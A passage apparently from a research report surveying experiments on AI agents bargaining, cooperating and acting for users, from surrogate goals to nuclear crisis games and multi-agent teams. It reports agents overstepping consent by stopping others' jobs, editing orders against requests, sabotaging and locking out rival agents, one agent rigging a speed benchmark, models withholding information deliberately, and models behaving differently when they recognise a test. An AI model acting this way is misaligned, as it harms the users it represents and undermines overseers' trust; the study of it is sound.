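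Another way to lose the option is to make it unattractive to others. Suppose surrogate goals work only when they are adopted first. If a government's early AI publicly commits to a crude demand, rivals may no longer trust a better-advised successor's offer of a harmless clash. DiGiovanni plans to collect such cases in a checklist for AI developers. This is a smaller task than choosing a whole bargaining policy, but developers have to do it before they make the commitments.

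### Tests on language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make mistakes that would rule out safe improvements. The tests will check whether a model endorses an irrevocable commitment without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether it suggests a safe improvement where one clearly fits. Other tests will check whether models understand safe improvements, reason correctly about other parties' incentives, and know which questions experts still dispute. The center intends to begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that have their own subagents. It then wants to see whether giving models good material on the subject improves their behavior.

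DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and doesn't know how well the findings will apply to future systems. The April 2026 agenda links to one preliminary example of a failure, which is not enough to show how common such mistakes are.

Oesterheld and colleagues have published results on the narrower question of whether people can give a language model a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumors would have cost. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had to the first.

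Just explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked badly, but two other methods came close to the target. One trained the model on examples in which it answered harmless threats as it had answered the real ones. The other split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a threat was harmless, then rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and finally answered the rewritten version. Nothing in the last conversation shows that the threat is harmless, so the model has no reason to resist more than usual.

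A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent oppose burning money in general. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the trained model and more than 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. The three-step method also had little or no effect on performance on tests of general ability.

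The experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind today's. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, until the instructions told them not to. The models could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob's agent might answer negative advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

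The experiment shows that an overseer could add a surrogate goal to an existing assistant with some surrounding code. It doesn't test whether models would think of the idea unprompted or whether a threatener would believe the assistant has this goal and switch targets.

### How early interference could backfire

Training an assistant on these ideas might change more than the developer intended. The assistant could learn that clashes are harmless and become bolder with everyone, including rivals that still use real weapons. Or it could become so wary of commitments that it delays the ones that make a safe improvement possible. DiGiovanni worries about such side effects, so he wants to correct only clear reasoning mistakes and leave models' general bargaining style alone.

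Surrogate goals also leave the fraudulent company as likely as before to get the restaurant owner's money, so an owner who wants to discourage extortion might prefer an assistant that never gives in. But that policy can deter only companies that learn of it in time, and others may spread the rumors anyway. The surrogate goal gives up a chance to deter extortion in return for protection when deterrence fails. This is a good trade if carrying out the threat would be catastrophic, but a worse one for a restaurant that receives minor threats every week.

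Some of the things overseers could do now carry more of these risks than others. Training assistants to use a particular improvement depends on questions about incentives that theorists haven't settled, and a mistake could affect every negotiation the assistants conduct. Reviewing planned commitments for ones that would rule out later improvements takes little effort and doesn't change how the assistants behave. DiGiovanni's plan for persuading AI companies is closer to this kind of review. It asks them to keep later improvements possible where that is easy, without asking for expensive changes to how they train their models.

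## Whether more capable models cooperate better: experiments in games

If capable AI will overcome coordination failures by itself, models should cooperate better as they become more capable. Researchers can already look for this trend by describing a game and its payoffs to today's language models, letting them play one another, and counting how often they reach the best joint outcome.

Models can miss that outcome because they lack the ability to cooperate, for instance if they misread the rules or misjudge their partners. They can also be able to cooperate but not inclined to, if their training or instructions favor taking as much as they can. General progress in AI should improve ability but won't necessarily improve inclination, since a better reasoner may only be quicker to notice that cheating would benefit it.

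### Fifteen models and 1,535 dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest tests. GPT-5.1 wrote its 1,535 short stories from a public catalogue of AI risks, and each story has the structure of one of six simple games. In one story, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

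Fifteen models each played both sides of every story, with no communication between the players. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. The table shows how often six of the models did so, in three of the games and overall.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Bach or Stravinsky | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 87 |
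| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 45 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 57 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 | 35 |
| **Average of all 15** | 47 | 77 | 47 | 61 |

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models and found no clear relationship between capability and joint results. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o cooperated far more than Gemini 3 Pro, although they are older and weaker.

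The Bach or Stravinsky results are the most relevant to bargaining, because the players want to agree but prefer different agreements. Two players who each tossed a coin would match half the time, so the models' average of 47 per cent is no better than chance. Unlike real negotiators, these players couldn't talk first. But models also did badly in Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome but trying for it is risky because the other player may not join in. GPT-5.2 reached that outcome in only 31 per cent of cases.

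The scores are fairly stable. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 of the stories, the overall results varied by less than two percentage points. But these scores are for models playing against themselves. When different models played each other, the average score was six points lower, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

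A year earlier, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated worse than ordinary chat models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pool, each token a player puts in earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to that player. Players could also join a group that let its members reward or punish each other.

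Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the original experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average and gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. The prompts set no goal, so o1-mini's low contributions didn't come from an instruction to be selfish.

This doesn't prove that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and most models played only five games, while two played only one. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at the low, medium and high reasoning settings, although the last figure comes from a single game.

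In a larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) distinguishes models' skill in games from their inclination to cooperate. The study covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and almost 52,000 plays. The models were about as good as one another at coordinating and at reasoning several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

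The trend also differed between developers. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small ones about 40 per cent, as the argument for delegating predicts. These comparisons are rough because the nine strongest models played only scripted opponents, once per condition, while the smaller models also played each other. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may therefore come from the difference in opponents.

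Affonso's games usually lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. A partner who used the first nine rounds to predict Gemini's behaviour in the tenth would have been wrong, which supports DiGiovanni's doubts about predicting a rival from its record in safer dealings.

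Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less when dividing a prize. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the prize, so a typical pair would have had little trouble agreeing. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of incompatible demands, though an even split is an easy choice when neither side has a special claim.

Newer models seem to understand games better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng et al., 2026) compared three older models with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in 20-round games against scripted partners. One game tested comprehension, because cooperating earned each player more whatever the partner did. The newer models almost always cooperated in that game, while the older ones didn't do so reliably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, some newer models kept cooperating to the end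 and others regularly defected in the last round.

None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Cooperation has risen across one developer's successive models and fallen across another's, so the earlier results are a poor guide to how these two would play.

### Able to help but not helping

Games like the Prisoner's Dilemma reward defection, so a model that defects may just be playing well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in a game without this incentive. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required information held by other copies. Sharing information carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks.

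OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had software handle one side of the exchange. In one version the software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, and in the other it answered all the requests and the models only had to make them and submit their work. The table shows output as a percentage of the simple program's.

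| Model | Model does everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When software answered its requests, o3 performed almost perfectly, so it understood the task. It failed when it had to send information to others. In their written reasoning, the models often described withholding information as a deliberate strategy. A small bonus for sharing largely fixed the problem. Models that lacked skill did about twice as well when given step-by-step instructions.

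The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. When its copies made their own requests, they answered 95 per cent of the requests they received, so they don't seem to have been unwilling to help. When the software made the requests instead, it asked every holder for every missing piece, and the copies may have struggled with the number of messages. Yadav and colleagues also found no correlation between cooperation and a popular ranking of chatbots, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

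Models can also cooperate regardless of whether it makes sense. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,950 games with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy all the units they have left.

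If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays and the chance of catastrophe is p, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group does better by paying only when p is above one half. At a risk of 10 per cent, for example, each keeps 36 on average if nobody pays. Four of the five models still paid about 20 at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several models correctly identified the better choice when Huynh and colleagues asked them separately, but they kept paying about the same amount. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly moved from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk.

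Paying exactly its share looks like excellent cooperation when a model plays copies of itself and the risk is high, but this habit was fragile in mixed groups. If five players paid exactly their share and the sixth stopped in the last round, the group often missed the target. Groups that had paid more than necessary could still reach it. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might plausibly deploy in large numbers, so stronger models than these might adapt better.

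They also simulated what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. In a single group of six, the model that paid least took over and the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, the model that paid exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. The furniture maker who wanted a tougher buying assistant might be disappointed, because a tough assistant earns more than the other members of its own group but may earn less than cooperative assistants do in groups that succeed.

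### Contracts, mediators and readable programs

The case for capable AI depends heavily on tools such as binding agreements, so a fair test should let the models use some. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired six models in every combination, three times each, in four games where a player can gain by cheating. The models, instructed to maximize their own points, made more than 50,000 decisions.

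Without any remedy, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models obtained under different rules, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average of six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
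|---|---|---|---|
| One game, no remedy | 7 | −13 | 14 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 | 50 | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 | 24 | 76 |
| Contract | 80 | 45 | 83 |

A contract changes the payoffs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give its victim 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator is a program that follows rules the players can read in advance and plays for everyone who hands their decision to it. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

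GPT-5.2 gained much more from these tools than GPT-4o did, which is good evidence that more capable systems are better at making and keeping deals. Information about a stranger's past behavior helped much less than contracts or mediators, recovering only 23 to 32 per cent of the possible gain. In simulations where the more successful models became more common, cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 per cent under repeated play, contracts and mediation.

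But the experimenters enforced the contracts perfectly. They also supplied the vote, with ties broken at random, so the models never had to bargain over whose contract to accept. The gains were also unequal, which would matter to an overseer as well as the average. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 on the same scale, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to partners that defected.

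In the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, remedies worked less evenly in games that aren't about cheating. They tested six models, adding to each story a paragraph that described a remedy. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, as in Bach or Stravinsky, a promise to give way encourages the other side to take advantage. Under contracts, a model that read that the other driver would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent of games. Non-binding messages raised them to 26 per cent.

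Programs that opponents can read could in theory make promises credible without a court, but they have been tested on a smaller scale. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them in ten matches, and before each new match they could read the program their opponent had used in the last one. The experiment had ten independent runs. Some copies were told to deceive and wrote programs with feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. This suggests that readable code limits the gain from deception, at least when both sides use the same model and the programs are short enough to read.

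### Bank runs and nuclear crises

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which investors may start a run on a fund. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with $1 each, and has to sell $1.50 of its assets for every $1 it pays out early. If 40 investors withdraw their $1, the fund sells $60 of its assets, leaving about 67 cents for each of the other 60. If the remaining assets then grow by 20 per cent, those who waited get 80 cents. If nobody withdraws, everyone gets $1.20. Investors therefore do better to wait if the others wait and to withdraw if the others withdraw.

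Anand and colleagues compared language models with simpler programs that learn by trial and error, in a game where investors choose whether to withdraw. When early sales cost little, the language models did better and withdrew almost only when it was efficient. Reasoning generally made runs less likely, which supports the view that more capable systems coordinate better. But when early sales were very costly, all the language models failed to coordinate under middling economic conditions, with or without explicit reasoning. Reasoning also made their withdrawals more volatile from round to round. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the game favors cooperation because no investor gains from a run.

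Conflict is more pronounced in Project Kahn, the simulation in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises and a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. When one side threatened or took a nuclear step, the other backed off only 25 per cent of the time. The models wrote perceptive assessments of their rivals but used them mainly to gain an advantage.

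In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them and never won. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Its opponents had often concluded from its earlier restraint that it would not strike. An overseer who had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have made the same mistake.

Some of the escalation was accidental, because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one and told only the side responsible. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Payne's percentages are rough because there were only 21 games and each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. Every game ended with a winner, so the results provide little evidence about how often the models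 would have accepted a settlement that both sides preferred.

Models look much less warlike when they answer single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and no model recommended a strike in more than 1.9 per cent.

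Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because small risks accumulate over a game. A 1.9 per cent chance on every turn adds up to about 26 per cent over 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. The rest may come from the different models, the roles Payne assigned, or the way each side's escalation provokes the other. Jensen and colleagues also found that models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. A government that consulted such a model once would not know whether it had received the model's usual advice.

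### From stated payoffs to real bargains

In most of these games, the players know exactly what every outcome is worth to both sides, which real negotiators seldom do. Models also play differently depending on how a game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to their stories about Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models defected in 91 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Abstract games may therefore make models look more selfish than they would be in a negotiation over timber, while stories may make them look kinder, because a story about autonomous weapons, for example, suggests which answer is responsible.

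Changes that shouldn't matter also affect the results. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves the game mathematically the same, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the scale changed how often models cooperated, and that the effect varied with the model and the language. This is a particular problem for using games worth a few points to predict behavior when millions of dollars or lives are at risk.

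A longer history of play can also make a model cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw one past round, but in 25 per cent when it saw 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however much history they saw. Trade talks between two companies could produce a much longer record than any of the games above.

Games also leave out much of what makes bargaining dangerous. The designers fix the options, usually make both players choose at the same time, and decide which promises are binding. An AI negotiating for a state might be able to commit itself first, invent a new threat, or refuse to learn what its rival had done. An experiment whose rules forbid these moves can't show whether the AI would make them. The model also loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed. An assistant that knew its overseer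 dreaded war might behave very differently, but a game played for points can't show whether it would.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models, and found them in only 0.34 per cent of samples. This figure is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of any of the six models studied, with accuracy better than chance but far from perfect. However, a model's internal activity can reflect a difference between prompts that never affects its behavior.

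A model that recognizes a test might cooperate because it expects someone to grade its ethics, or launch missiles because it knows the war is fictional. Anthropic found that when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, the model sometimes behaved worse. Awareness of testing also seems to increase with a model's size, which complicates any comparison by capability. For example, Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its smaller ones in Affonso's games, but this could be because they were better at recognizing a test.

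## What happens when AI agents act for different people: experiments and trials

In some experiments, unlike in games with stated payoffs, each agent acts for a particular person, buying, selling or booking something. Researchers can then examine what that person gained and whether the agent followed its instructions.

### Trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded colored chips worth real money. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. If a player who valued blue chips at $0.20 swapped five of them for five green chips from a player who valued blue at $0.90, the first would gain $1.50 and the second $2.00. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine in each game,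 and couldn't talk.

After 216 people had played, Qian and colleagues gave the same starting chips to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program they had written for this game. The program estimates what the chips are worth to the other players, updates its estimates after each accepted or refused offer, and proposes the swap it expects to gain the most from. Groups of these programs made 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colors. People and GPT-4o made between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini made 42 to 45 per cent. A result of 100 per cent would not be expected, because players with private values face the kind of limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved.

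GPT-4o gained about as much as people did but bargained differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were dealing with anonymous strangers. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and their copies readily accepted. The models also traded so early that they sometimes lacked the chips for a better offer later. The program asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused.

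Every group contained only one kind of player, so the totals are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would do against a tougher opponent. If GPT-4o had played with two copies of the program, they would probably have taken most of the gains. The program also had unusually easy partners, since its copies accept any swap that benefits them, however lopsided, while people who resent an unfair offer might refuse it. The language models date from 2024, and their prompts included little about strategy, so today's models might bargain harder. Generous agents rarely get stuck in incompatible demands, but the people they act for get a worse deal.

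### What a weaker agent costs its user

Anthropic measured that cost with real goods in Project Deal, a market in its office. It gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

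At the same time, the company ran three more copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, acted for everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

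The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65. The owner of the furniture firm might look for a tougher assistant after losing out on the oak order, but only if they can tell that theirs was too soft.

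A low price isn't a coordination failure, because both sides still prefer the sale to no sale. But weak agents can also fail to reach any deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tests AI buyers against AI sellers, and weaker buyer models with small budgets often haggled without ever ending the talks. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyer models tended to accept the first price below the budget. An agent with $1,000 to spend on an $800 phone might therefore agree to $790 at once. Users may pay more if they tell the agent how much money is available.

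In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market for Microsoft in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. Strong models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to take the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Krier's vision of agents that settle disputes over traffic and noise requires them to compare offers, which these models did badly. A marketplace could reduce the bias by holding all proposals until a deadline.

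### Instructions and missing information

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to haggle hard. Those who were selling got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on prices, and hard-bargaining buyers didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions, though. One negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to.

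Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Prompts that emphasized warmth did better overall, while prompts that emphasized dominance won a larger share of the value in the deals their agents reached. Entrants who design a whole strategy probably influence an agent more than employees who mention a preference in an interview.

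Anthropic tried again in September 2026 with a simpler market. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The company reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. If the model matters more than the instructions, an overseer who means to delegate only the negotiation also hands over part of the policy, and the developer who trained the model has set much of that part.

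The agents in the book market traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When agents ranked pairs of books, they agreed with their users 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is good for a five-minute chat, but a better negotiator with the same information would still often get the wrong book. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

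A quick question to the user would have prevented that purchase. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) points out that earlier studies of agents dealing with other agents involved users only before the task began, if at all. Some of those studies found that agents behaved worse or failed to stay loyal to their users, but they can't show how much consulting users during the task would help. The third premise of the argument for delegating relies on such consultation.

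### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent acting for several people with different goals to a setup in which each person has their own agent and the agents can message one another. It tests five recent models on 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. In the scenarios, researchers share a budget of computing tokens, programmers share a queue for getting their code into a release, patients share a clinic's full calendar, or a group shares a food order or a booking. Nobody can get everything they want, but there are sensible compromises.

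The table shows results for two Claude models. For the token budget and the release queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who had to move.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
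|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Release queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honored it about twice as often as a team did.

The causes differed between settings. With the token budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the total improved at the expense of users whose agents hadn't consented.

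At the clinic, Opus 5 agents were too reluctant to disturb anyone and often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. In the group orders, other agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message before it paid in only about half to two thirds of runs. At least one agent edited the order against the request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues couldn't show that these edits and claims caused the poor results, but few users would have approved of them.

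Each problem needed its own remedy. For the token budget, a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size, and groups of four and eight did better than a single agent when the lead was told to rank jobs by value. In the release queue, teams reached 97 per cent of the best value once everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead had dropped the last item. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead, as long as they knew the priorities. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent with a rule against putting off urgent patients and instructions to act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent's rate was 84 per cent, but it didn't have the extra instructions.

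Having a lead did not help with the group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 runs that had failed, the agents kept the special request in 47 per cent of reruns with a lead and 46 per cent without one. Software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73 per cent for Opus 5, and from 30 to 62 per cent for Sonnet 5.

A single agent acting for all the users resembles Dai's merger of two AIs, and it avoids many of these failures because it receives all their requests. It worked in these tests partly because the users had no reason to distrust it. Two companies in a lawsuit would each want to know who had trained the shared agent, and would hesitate to tell it the worst settlement they would accept.

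### Nobody responsible for the whole

Teams of agents could do worse than a single agent even when their members shared the same goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a team the same goals and the same Claude model. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all AI agents, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

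The agents had to choose between staying within budget and saving lives, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the budget of $1,000 per patient covered treatment for only 14. Teams chose the budget more often. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

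In another task, the software recommended news articles and had to trade popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. These five models do not show the trend that Hammond and colleagues expect, in which failures among agents that share a goal become less of a problem as AI improves. A developer who had tested teams only on the news task would have badly misjudged the strongest model.

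Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Programmers in the sepsis teams kept to their own parts. They were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. Lone agents' software caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases on average, but adjusting statistically for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation fits the news task less well, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

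Agents are often right to keep to their own part, as the GPT agents that stopped other people's jobs illustrate. That makes the problem hard to train away, because an agent can't always tell whether it should step in. Group chats didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. For Opus 4.6 on the news task, it only narrowed the gap.

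The remedy also worked in a third kind of task, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a lone agent did, but teams with an ethics lead from outside the chain of command wrote more ethical ones than the lone agent.

### What better models fixed

Some failures shrank as models improved. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. All the models soon assumed that the other agents were hindering them on purpose and sabotaged each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable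 model, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. But the strongest models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, and could lock them out faster than weaker models could.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the programming languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for ways of measuring speed that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for. Torges predicted that bargainers who disagree about an outcome would also disagree about the standard for choosing it, and the Rust agent's maneuvers fit that prediction. But the others didn't keep disputing the standard, so the regress ended after one step. Their users might well have preferred a working program in the wrong language to endless sabotage, but nobody asked them. In other runs, the agents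 cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide, which is closer to what the third premise describes.

Mythos 5 was also far better than other Claude models at sharing knowledge. When four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Newer models were better at working out which of several informants was lying.

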